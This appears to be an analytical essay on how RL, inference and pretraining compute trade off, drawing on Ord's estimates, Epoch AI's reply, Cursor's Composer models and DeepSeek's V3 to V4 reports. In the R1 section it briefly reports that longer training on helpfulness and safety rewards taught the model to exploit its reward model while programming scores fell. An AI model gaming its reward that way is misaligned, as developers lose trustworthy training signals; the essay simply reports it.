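When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students. One plotted accuracy against RL compute and the other against inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from both compute axes, but Ord could see that the axes were logarithmic and that each covered about two orders of magnitude. Ord's revised essay reproduces a later version of the chart with relative numbers that confirm this.

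The slopes are 30 points per order of magnitude for inference and 16.5 for RL, a ratio of 1.8 that Ord rounds to 2. A hundredfold increase in inference compute took o1 from about 20 to 80 per cent. The same gain from RL alone would take 3.6 orders of magnitude more compute, a factor of about 4,300. Ord rounds this up to four orders of magnitude to get 10,000.

The inference slope is fairly typical. Ord found that using 100 times as much inference compute also raised scores from roughly 20 to 80 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a mock AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. For some other models and benchmarks, scores rose more slowly or levelled off below 80 per cent.

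Ord also estimated the RL slope from a curve in OpenAI's o3 launch video. The curve covers three orders of magnitude of RL compute for o1 and one more for o3. Accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26 to 88 per cent, or 15.5 points per order of magnitude. OpenAI had therefore increased RL compute by a factor of 10,000 and seen roughly the gain that Ord's rule predicts, at least on this competition.

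Ord's other check compares finished models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. One order of magnitude of RL was therefore worth about half an order of magnitude of inference, which again gives a rate of 2. In turn, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. This would also give a rate of 2 if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, but Ord had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so the comparison can't confirm the rate. In both comparisons, the effect attributed to RL also includes every other improvement between the two models.

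Ord suspects that no other company's RL scales much better than OpenAI's, because their best models were roughly as good. That is weak evidence, because a company can also keep up through better pretraining. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) estimates that Google used less than 5 per cent as much compute for post-training as for pretraining when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro.

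Readers can learn little from the straight lines alone about how a model improves. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, an earlier essay by Ord, notes that brute force can produce a similar line. Ord made an educated guess that o1 did better than brute force, but he could not tell from OpenAI's chart.

### The step to pretraining

OpenAI used about 100 times as much pretraining compute for each new generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4. To work out how much RL would give a similar improvement, Ord combined his own rate of two orders of magnitude of RL compute per order of inference with a rate of 1.5 orders of inference per order of pretraining, which he took from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson. Two orders of magnitude of pretraining are then worth three of inference and six of RL, so matching one GPT generation would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

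The borrowed rate is the weaker part of this calculation, since neither source studied reasoning models. Rounding also greatly affects the result. Jones measured 1.2 orders of magnitude of inference per order of magnitude of training, but Ord uses 1.5. Using 1.2 and the unrounded 1.8 from the o1 chart reduces the millionfold increase to about 23,000-fold.

Ord also had RL curves only for AIME, a test that suits RL unusually well. A new GPT generation improved a much wider range of skills, and RL on maths problems might not produce such broad gains at any scale.

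### How much of the gain came from longer reasoning

RL improves a model's answers at a given length and teaches it to use longer reasoning traces. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the two effects using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the pair that Ho and Berg had studied. He drew a line through the newer model's scores at different token counts and extended it back to the number of tokens the older model wrote. The gap at that point between the line and the older model's score is the gain that training produced at equal length. The rest of the improvement comes from writing more tokens.

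| Test | Gain at equal length, in points | Gain from longer reasoning, in points | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition maths) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longest traces were about 30 times as long as the older model's answers on MATH level 5, and more than ten times as long on GPQA Diamond. Ord's shares are higher than Ho and Berg's share of one half because he also counts as inference the extra tokens that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote without extended thinking.

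The 92 per cent figure is probably too high, because the older model scored close to zero on the mock AIME, where a straight line can't be right. Ord still found that longer reasoning contributed more when he used an S-curve instead.

The gains in the second column also depend on RL, because the older model had not learned to use such long traces. A follower with plenty of inference chips but no RL might therefore gain very little from the chips. A follower that copies the training but lacks the compute for the extra tokens would gain only 4 to 9 points on these tests, out of a possible 24 to 49.

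### What another tenfold increase costs

If a developer has used r times as much compute for RL as for pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10r)/(1 + r).

| RL compute before the increase, relative to pretraining | Total before | Total after | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
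| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. If RL compute started at 1 per cent of pretraining compute, OpenAI used 9 per cent more training compute and got an improvement that would otherwise have required three times as many tokens in every answer.

By July 2025 xAI seemed to have reached the third row. Its launch video for Grok 4 showed a chart on which RL compute was about as large as pretraining compute. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that the company said it had used ten times as much RL compute as for Grok 3. If pretraining compute was the same for both models, total training compute rose by a factor of 1.8, as in the second row, and the next tenfold increase in RL compute would multiply the total by 5.5.

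Grok 4's improvement over Grok 3 doesn't show how much that tenfold increase helped. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* reports that xAI also made training six times as efficient and added tasks from many fields beyond maths and programming.

Ord estimates that RL compute had grown about a millionfold across the industry by October 2025, while total training compute had at most doubled. Another millionfold increase in RL compute would multiply the total by about half a million, which he rounds up to a million. He calculates that xAI would then have to replace each of its 200,000 chips with five new datacentres and run them on five years' worth of the world's electricity. He originally expected cheap RL scaling to end after one more tenfold increase, but in the revised version he allows for a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

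More RL can still take less compute than longer answers after that point if a model has enough users. Suppose a developer has used 1 unit of compute each on pretraining and RL. Increasing RL tenfold adds 9 units, while tripling the length of every answer adds twice the compute that inference would otherwise use. If the two bring the same improvement, as Ord's rate implies, RL takes less compute once inference over the model's lifetime would otherwise exceed 4.5 units, a little over twice the training compute so far. The calculation assumes that the extra RL doesn't itself lengthen answers, though it often does.

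### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026 Denain, replying to Ord on behalf of Epoch AI, objected that Ord took slopes from a handful of points on axes without numbers, and that scaling trends often depend on details outsiders can't see. The later chart has relative labels, so the objection about the axes doesn't apply to it. The o3 curve adds points over a wider range, but it comes from the same developer and the same competition.

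Better algorithms are a more serious problem for Ord's estimate. Epoch AI cites experiments in which an improved RL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while RL was a tiny part of the total cost, so it has probably found large improvements since. If OpenAI's RL slope has doubled, one order of magnitude of RL compute is worth about one order of magnitude of inference compute, and the millionfold figure falls to about a thousandfold.

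The experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Comparing slopes can also mislead if one recipe is closer to its ceiling or starts to fail, as DeepSeek's method did in the experiments by Khatri and colleagues. The doubled slope is therefore a reason to doubt that Ord's rate still holds, but a new rate can't be derived from it.

Epoch AI also notes that developers have spent much of their recent RL compute on new kinds of tasks, instead of pushing maths and programming as far as possible. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that RL on tasks for coding agents neither raised nor lowered the model's scores on science and maths problems that it answers in one go. A developer that increases RL tenfold by adding nine such unrelated fields would see no change on AIME, even if the model had become much more useful. This could distort comparisons between successive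 models, such as o3 and GPT-5, more than a curve from a single training run.

In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI agrees that for tasks a model can already solve, adding inference often seems to use compute more efficiently than adding RL. It adds that Ord's inference slopes mostly leave out techniques such as choosing the best of many attempts, so inference may be worth even more than he estimates. But RL also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference, and there is no exchange rate between RL and inference for those tasks.

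Ord's rate of 2 and the factor of 10,000 both hold up as descriptions of OpenAI's first reasoning models on competition maths. Neither should be treated as a constant for 2026, because recipes and tasks have changed. The factor of a million is little more than a guess. The cost arithmetic holds whatever the true rate is, because it doesn't depend on any slope.

### OpenAI's shared base model

A developer that keeps one pretrained model and increases RL provides a natural experiment. Kourabi and Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of OpenAI's progress came from post-training and longer reasoning. Over that period OpenAI kept up with Anthropic, xAI and Google, which also gained from larger pretraining runs.

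Ord's token comparisons would be more reliable if the models shared a base, since each token would take about the same compute in every model. But OpenAI may have used GPT-4.1 as the base for o3. Kourabi and Patel also say that OpenAI feeds data from post-training back into mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected text, so the base may have changed while keeping the same name.

This history also can't be used to separate the effects of RL and inference. The Decoder reports that McAleese of OpenAI attributed o3's lead over o1 to more RL, but OpenAI said in its announcement that it had increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning by an order of magnitude. If both of Ord's slopes applied, about two-thirds of the gain would have come from more inference and one-third from more RL.

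### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has disclosed more. It released its first coding model, Composer 1, in late 2025 and Composer 1.5 in February 2026. Cursor says it increased RL more than 20-fold for Composer 1.5. Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that both versions use the same pretrained model and that post-training took more compute than pretraining.

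Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) later gave scores for these models and for Composer 2, which Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The table uses those scores, all from tests Cursor ran itself. CursorBench consists of real tasks from the company's engineers, and the other two tests are public.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
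|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

A factor of 20 is 1.3 orders of magnitude, so from Composer 1 to 1.5, scores rose per order of magnitude of RL by 4.8 points on CursorBench, 6.9 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 6.1 on Terminal-Bench. These slopes are less than half of o1's on AIME. Scores on coding tasks may rise more slowly with RL than scores on competition maths, and points on different tests aren't equivalent. A ceiling on the benchmarks probably doesn't explain the difference, because all the scores lie between 38 and 66 per cent.

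Even these slopes may overstate the gain from RL alone. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, the new version adjusts its thinking time to the difficulty of the problem and summarizes its work so it can continue for longer. Some of the 6 to 9 points may come from these changes in how the model uses inference.

The increase also took a fair amount of compute. If post-training was nearly all RL and used as much compute as pretraining after the 20-fold increase, it started at 5 per cent of pretraining compute. Total training compute then rose from 1.05 to 2 times pretraining compute, a factor of 1.9. Another 20-fold increase in RL compute would multiply total training compute by 10.5.

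Composer 2's much larger gain can't be credited to RL alone, because Cursor first gave Kimi K2.5 further pretraining on text that was mostly code. To see how the two stages interact, Cursor trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model with different amounts of this pretraining, then gave each the same RL. The versions with lower loss earned higher rewards after the same number of RL steps, as in the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues.

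Composer 2's gain over Kimi K2.5 also varied widely between tests, from 25 points on CursorBench to 14 on Terminal-Bench and 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Moonshot reports a score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which would reduce the gain there to less than a point. Someone who saw only that comparison might conclude that the extra training barely helped. Cursor trained Composer 2 with the same tools that its customers use and on tasks chosen to resemble their requests, so a large gain on CursorBench is unsurprising.

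In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5, which is built on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2. *Elon's Secret Weapon* gives its score on SWE-bench Multilingual as 79.8 per cent, 6 points higher than Composer 2. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* cites a Cursor graphic that attributes about 85 per cent of the model's total compute to Cursor's own training. This implies that Cursor used almost six times as much compute as Moonshot used to make Kimi K2.5, although Cursor's share includes further pretraining as well as RL.

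Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the model began to solve most of its training problems during RL, so Cursor had to keep finding and creating harder ones. The company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. It doesn't give a matching figure for RL compute, so the 6 points can't be turned into a slope.

Cursor is pretraining its next, much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute in total. Cursor had put most of its own compute into improving existing models, but it evidently expects a better base model to be worth the additional compute. This fits the compute arithmetic, since further tenfold increases in RL had come to require a lot of compute.

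### RL curves published in 2026

Meta and Cursor published RL curves for new models in 2026. In Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the model's success rate on its training tasks rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps, both for one attempt and for at least one success in 16. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks that Meta had left out of training. Cursor found that RL on Composer 2 raised both the average score and the best score among several attempts. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, models did better with one attempt after RL but worse with many. The newer runs may have been longer or had more varied tasks, but neither company tested what caused the difference.

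Microsoft AI reports that scores rose in a nearly straight line over thousands of RL steps on AIME 2025, SWE-bench Verified and a set of hard programming problems. Its model had not been trained on any reasoning traces before RL, and the final version scored 97 per cent on AIME 2025. But the curves for maths and programming problems span more than one base model. When a run collapsed or a better pretrained model became available, Microsoft AI fine-tuned a fresh model on about a million of the old one's reasoning traces and continued RL from there. Those curves therefore include some gains from better pretraining.

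The number of steps also doesn't show how much compute the improvement took. Microsoft AI raised the limit on each attempt from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 as training went on. If the average attempt grew as much as the limit, each late step used at least 16 times as much compute as an early one. A line that is straight when plotted against steps would then be flatter when plotted against compute, as Ord calculated for R1-Zero. Microsoft AI also generated 16 attempts at each problem to check its difficulty and discarded problems that were too easy or too hard, which used compute without adding steps.

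Meta's run shows that RL can also help by reducing the amount of reasoning a model needs. Meta penalized long reasoning during training. On AIME and some other tests, the model at first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its reasoning again to reach higher scores. In the middle phase, RL compute directly replaced inference compute. Meta's announcement doesn't include token counts or the amount of RL compute, so outsiders can't calculate the exchange rate between the two.

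## A developer's own accounts: how DeepSeek divided limited compute, from V3 to V4

DeepSeek has published more about how it divides its compute than the developers behind those charts. Its technical reports give chip-hours by stage for two models and a rough share for a third. They also describe in detail how the company reduced the compute needed for long attempts. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip with slower links between chips. Nvidia made the H800 for China after the United States restricted exports of the H100.

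### V3: almost everything on pretraining

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) counts compute in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip in use for an hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | 95.6% |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | 4.3% |
| Post-training | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Total | 2,788,000 | |

At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost is $5.6 million. Pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.2 × 10¹⁸ per GPU-hour. These figures are close to what standard formulas predict, though they surprised many people. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million GPU-hours for such a model, and concludes that V3 is consistent with known scaling laws.

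The 0.2 per cent for post-training is misleadingly low, because V3 learned from models that DeepSeek trained separately. DeepSeek used an internal version of R1 to write V3's fine-tuning examples for maths, programming and logic, but R1's answers, though accurate, were too long. DeepSeek therefore used fine-tuning and hundreds of RL steps to train an expert model for each domain that combined R1's accuracy with a shorter style. It then fine-tuned V3 on the experts' best answers. It is unclear whether the 5,000 GPU-hours include training these experts, but they can't include an RL run like the one that produced R1-Zero, which used 20 times as many.

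### R1: what RL added to the bill

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying RL directly to V3's pretrained base model. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and in the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 steps. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English.

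For R1 itself, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. It ran RL on tasks with checkable answers, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model answer many questions several times, kept about 600,000 correct answers, added 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.
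4. It ran another 1,700 steps of RL, with rewards for helpfulness and safety in the last 400.

DeepSeek trained only briefly on the helpfulness and safety rewards because longer training taught the model to exploit the reward model. In one run, the reward kept rising while scores on programming contests fell.

A supplement to the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in 2025, gives the training cost. Training R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 chips, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Training R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips, or 41,000 GPU-hours, and creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000. The total of 147,000 GPU-hours comes to $294,000 at the same assumed rental price.

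The two training runs took a total of 142,000 GPU-hours, equal to 5.3 per cent of V3's pretraining and just under 5 per cent of the combined GPU-hours for V3 and R1. RL alone accounts for slightly less, because R1's hours include fine-tuning.

RL's share of the arithmetic was far smaller than its share of chip time. R1-Zero's RL run used 3.8 per cent as many GPU-hours as pretraining, but only about 0.25 per cent as many FLOP if its attempts averaged 5,000 tokens. A GPU-hour of RL would then have done about a sixteenth as much arithmetic as a GPU-hour of pretraining, or an eighth if the attempts averaged 10,000 tokens.

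Part of the difference comes from attention, which the count leaves out and matters more in long attempts. Generating text also makes poor use of chips. The chip must read the model's parameters from memory for each new token, which is efficient only if it is working on many attempts at once. Efficiency therefore falls near the end of a batch, when only the longest attempts are still running.

A developer with a fixed number of chips therefore spends more chip time on RL than a FLOP count suggests. If the extra chip time per FLOP is the same at every scale, the exchange rate per order of magnitude stays the same.

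The $294,000 covers only the final runs. It excludes V3's pretraining, which R1 depends on, as well as failed runs, staff and trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model. V3's total also excludes earlier research and experiments. The two costs can't be fully separated, because DeepSeek used an early R1 to help train V3, then reused some of V3's fine-tuning data to train R1 and used V3 to judge some of R1's answers.

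### V3.2: post-training passes a tenth

By December 2025 DeepSeek thought that open models were falling further behind closed ones. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes this to inefficient attention, weak performance as agents, and too little compute for post-training. DeepSeek raised its own post-training budget to more than 10 per cent of the cost of pretraining. If "pretraining" here refers to V3's pretraining, the post-training budget was at least 266,000 GPU-hours, or 1.8 times R1's total. The paper gives neither the GPU-hours nor RL's share of them.

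A tenth is still low at Ord's rate, where three orders of magnitude of RL compute give the same gain as one of pretraining. The best split would then give RL a third as much compute as pretraining. This holds for GPU-hours as well as FLOP, because a constant penalty on RL doesn't change the best split. If Ord's rate is right and DeepSeek's share was not far above a tenth, DeepSeek would have gained more from extra RL than from extra pretraining. xAI had raised its RL compute to about the level of its pretraining compute five months earlier.

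DeepSeek made V3.2 by training the latest version of V3 on another 946 billion tokens so that it could use a form of attention that needs less compute. At V3's rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, this took roughly 170,000 GPU-hours, more than all of R1's post-training. DeepSeek evidently expected to save at least that much compute in RL and inference.

DeepSeek then trained specialist models with RL in six domains, including maths, programming and web search, and used them to generate training examples for the final model. The final model performed almost as well as the specialists, and thousands of further RL steps on a mixture of tasks closed the remaining gap.

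A variant called V3.2-Speciale, which DeepSeek trained with a smaller penalty for long reasoning, matched Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tests. DeepSeek acknowledges that, because of its smaller training compute budget, V3.2 has less world knowledge and needs more tokens than Gemini to produce answers of the same quality. DeepSeek was therefore making up for some of the missing training with extra inference compute, which it has to use again for every answer.

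### V4: more pretraining, and specialists merged into one model

DeepSeek released V4 in two sizes in April 2026. The values in the last column are calculated from the figures in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), using the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Pretraining FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
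| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

V4-Pro took about three times as much pretraining compute as V3, and V4-Flash took a quarter less. Before post-training, V4-Flash still outscored V3.2 on most tests, though not on some maths and programming ones. Better data and methods more than made up for the lower compute.

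For post-training, DeepSeek again fine-tuned a specialist for each domain and improved it with RL. It also trained separate specialists for different lengths of reasoning. But it replaced the final stage of mixed RL with on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own attempts and learns from the specialists' probabilities for every next token. Training minimizes

L = Σ wᵢ D_KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

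Here π is the final model, πᵢ is specialist *i*, and wᵢ is the weight DeepSeek gives that specialist. D_KL measures how far the final model's probabilities are from the specialist's, averaged over text the final model generates. DeepSeek merged more than ten specialists this way.

On-policy distillation takes about as much compute per token as RL. If one specialist of the same size checks each attempt, the total is 10 FLOP per parameter per token, the same as for RL with a frozen copy of the model. But the model gets a correction at every token instead of one score per attempt, so it can learn much more from the same number of attempts. The specialists still need ordinary RL to discover their skills, so on-policy distillation only reduces the compute needed to combine them.

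DeepSeek doesn't give GPU-hours for V4 or say what share of its compute went to post-training. The number of specialists isn't enough to work out that share, because the length of their RL runs is also unknown. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the share kept rising after V3.2.

Comparing V4's two sizes shows where extra inference can replace pretraining. V4-Pro used 3.9 times as much pretraining compute as V4-Flash. The table gives their scores, in per cent, without a reasoning trace and at the longest reasoning setting.

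| Test | Flash, no trace | Flash, longest | Pro, no trace | Pro, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT (competition maths) | 40.8 | 94.8 | 31.7 | 95.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 55.2 | 91.6 | 56.8 | 93.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (computer tasks) | 49.1 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 67.9 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (facts) | 23.1 | 34.1 | 45.0 | 57.9 |

On maths and programming problems, long reasoning nearly removes the difference between Flash and Pro. On facts and computer tasks, Flash at its longest reasoning setting scores lower than Pro with no reasoning. A follower with a small pretraining budget can therefore catch up on some tests by letting its model reason for longer, but on others even the longest available reasoning is not enough.

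### How engineering changed the rates

DeepSeek's savings affect exchange rates in two ways. Some reduce the compute used by every attempt by a constant factor, which moves the RL curve to the left without changing its slope. Others save more as attempts get longer, which makes the curve steeper.

Sparse experts belong mostly to the first group. V3 uses 5.5 per cent of its parameters for each token and V4-Pro uses 3.1 per cent, so pretraining, RL and inference all take far fewer FLOP than if the models used every parameter. The chips still have to hold all the parameters in memory.

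Sparse experts also make RL harder to run. The software that generates attempts may send a token to different experts than the training software does. Training then adjusts parameters that were not used in the attempt. DeepSeek found that to keep RL stable, it had to record which experts were used during generation and use the same ones during training.

Low-precision arithmetic also saves a roughly constant factor. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers. In V4's RL, the model generates attempts with the experts' parameters stored in 4 bits, which halves the memory they take up and the data chips must read for each token. Storing them in 4 bits doesn't speed up the arithmetic, because current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than two 8-bit numbers.

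DeepSeek also wrote software that lets chips exchange data while they calculate. The software made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, and workloads such as RL generation up to 1.96 times as fast. If generation takes nearly all of the time in RL, doubling its speed is roughly equivalent to doubling RL compute, an increase of 0.3 orders of magnitude. At the slope Ord read from OpenAI's o1 chart, that would be a one-time gain of about 5 points on AIME.

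A smaller saving comes from how DeepSeek handles interruptions. Its scheduler can stop any job to free chips for a more urgent one. V4's RL system saves every token as the model writes it, so an interrupted attempt can continue from where it stopped. Restarting attempts from scratch would waste compute. It would also train the model to write less, because short attempts are more likely to finish before an interruption.

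Cheaper attention is the main saving that grows with length. In V3, each new token attends to all the earlier ones, and by Epoch AI's estimate attention takes as much compute as the parameters at about 5,000 tokens. Measured in units of the parameters' compute for one token, a trace of L tokens therefore takes

L + L² / 10,000

A trace of 10,000 tokens takes 20,000 units of compute and one of 100,000 takes 1.1 million, which is 55 times as much for ten times the length. V3.2 instead uses a small component that takes little compute to select 2,048 earlier tokens for each new token to attend to. The longer trace then takes about ten times as much compute as the shorter one, plus a smaller amount for the selection.

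Suppose making a trace ten times as long adds 30 points to a score. With V3's attention, the longer trace takes 1.74 orders of magnitude more inference compute, so the gain is about 17 points per order of magnitude. With V3.2's attention, it is nearly 30 points per order of magnitude. If one order of magnitude of pretraining compute was equivalent to 1.74 orders of magnitude of inference compute at these lengths with V3's attention, it would be equivalent to only a little over one with V3.2's.

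RL also benefits from more efficient attention. Ord's calculation that the growing length of attempts halves RL's slope assumed that the compute for an attempt is proportional to its length. If attention dominates, compute grows with the square of the length and the slope falls to a third of its original value. More efficient attention brings the slope back towards half.

V4 goes further by compressing the record of earlier text. Some of its layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry and select up to 1,024 entries for each new token. Others merge every 128 tokens and use all the resulting entries, about 7,800 for a text of a million tokens. At that length, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the FLOP per token that V3.2 needs, and V4-Flash needs 10 per cent. V4-Pro also needs a tenth of V3.2's memory for earlier text.

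The 27 per cent figure applies only to a token at the end of a very long text. On short texts, V4-Pro probably needs about a third more FLOP per token than V3.2, because it has 49 billion active parameters instead of 37 billion. The average saving over a million-token attempt is also smaller than the saving at the end. V4's design therefore greatly reduces the compute needed for long agent tasks but does little to reduce it for short questions.

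### Scarcity and diffusion

DeepSeek's record can support the view that a shortage of chips forced it to become efficient. V3's training software hides the delays caused by slow links between chips, and V4's new software lets chips with slow links work at nearly full speed. DeepSeek also tested that software on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. If only the follower benefits from such efficiency gains, a ratio of chips overstates the leader's advantage. For example, a leader with nine times the follower's chips could run only 4.5 times as many attempts if each of its attempts needed twice as much compute.

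But developers have reason to save compute even without a shortage. Leading developers pay far larger inference bills than DeepSeek and have just as much reason to reduce them. They may have had similar methods before DeepSeek published its own, in which case DeepSeek was catching up. No one can observe what DeepSeek would have built with more chips.

A leader can also adopt these methods, since DeepSeek published the designs, released V4's parameters and made much of the software public. V4 itself uses techniques that DeepSeek credits to OpenAI and Thinking Machines. Once both sides have a method that halves the compute needed for an attempt, the leader can again run nine times as many attempts as the follower. The leader may even gain more from efficient attention, because it has the compute to run the longest attempts, where the saving is greatest. Switching takes extra training, 946 billion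 tokens in V3.2's case, but a leader with more chips can do this more easily.

DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the best closed models by about 3 to 6 months. It bases this on standard reasoning tests, where V4-Pro at its longest reasoning setting scored slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newsletter ChinaTalk writes in *DeepSeek V4* that the gap feels larger.

The lag also depends on the task. On 30 programming tasks from DeepSeek's own engineers, V4-Pro solved 67 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, then five months old, solved 70 per cent, a difference of one task. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge, V4-Pro scored 57.9 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6 per cent. DeepSeek came closest where RL and long reasoning help most, and was much further behind on factual knowledge, which depends mainly on pretraining.

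## Distillation, published recipes and open weights: how followers avoid part of the cost

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the 800,000 examples it had collected for R1, most of them reasoning traces. The best of the six scored within 10 points of R1 on hard maths and science tests, without any RL of its own. Such distillation lets the model being trained (the student) skip much of the RL that the stronger model (the teacher) needed. Published training methods and downloadable models can also save a follower experiments and pretraining.

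### Why a trace costs less to copy than to find

In RL, a model has to find a right answer before it can learn from it. If it succeeds on 1 per cent of attempts, it needs 100 attempts on average for each success. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, those attempts take 133 times as much compute as fine-tuning once on a successful trace of the same length, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. On a problem the model already solves half the time, the factor is only 2.7. Distillation therefore saves the most compute on problems that the student would rarely solve alone.

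The student also gets more information from each trace than from a pass-or-fail score, which carries at most one bit per attempt. A trace gives the student a target at every token, so even at a tenth of a bit per token, a trace of 5,355 tokens, the average length in DeepSeek's set, carries over 500 bits.

According to *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), generating a model's attempts during RL takes most of the compute in post-training, and developers usually throw these attempts away. The paper proposes sharing them with the "compute-poor". Fine-tuning a student on all of them works worse than ordinary distillation, since many come from early versions of the teacher that hadn't yet learned to reason well. The paper's method therefore uses only some of the attempts, relying on the finding that those most likely under the student are also likely under the teacher.

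### Three kinds of distillation

The simplest kind is fine-tuning on the teacher's traces. Training minimizes

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π_S(yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the *i*th of the N tokens in the teacher's trace, and π_S(yᵢ) is the probability the student assigns to that token given the tokens before it. Training this way requires only the teacher's text, so a follower can distill a closed model, which it can query but not download.

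A developer that also has the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match them:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ π_T(v) log π_S(v)

The inner sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, and π_T is the teacher's probability. If the teacher gives two possible next tokens almost equal probability, the student learns to do the same, whereas a single trace would include only one of them. Epoch AI notes that "distillation" originally meant only this kind of training.

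In both cases the student learns from text the teacher wrote. In use, the student has to continue its own text, which may contain mistakes unlike anything in its training, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used to merge V4's specialists, avoids this mismatch. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines the method as one in which the student writes the attempts and a fixed teacher supplies its probabilities at every token.

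That normally requires the teacher's weights. A follower without them can ask a closed model to grade the student's attempts and use the grades as rewards in RL. This gives one score per attempt instead of a correction at every token, but it works on tasks that software can't check.

### How much RL compute distillation saves

DeepSeek compared distillation with RL on the same base model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of RL, and the other learned from the 800,000 examples. The scores are percentages.

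| Test | RL only | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The settings in *DeepSeek-R1* allow a rough estimate of the compute. With 512 attempts per step, the RL run made over 5 million attempts. If they averaged 5,000 tokens, and each token took 10 FLOP per parameter because the method also runs a frozen copy of the model, the run took about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. The distilled model trained on 4.3 billion tokens two or three times at 6 FLOP per parameter, which comes to about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Distillation therefore took between a fifth and a third of the RL run's compute and produced the better model.

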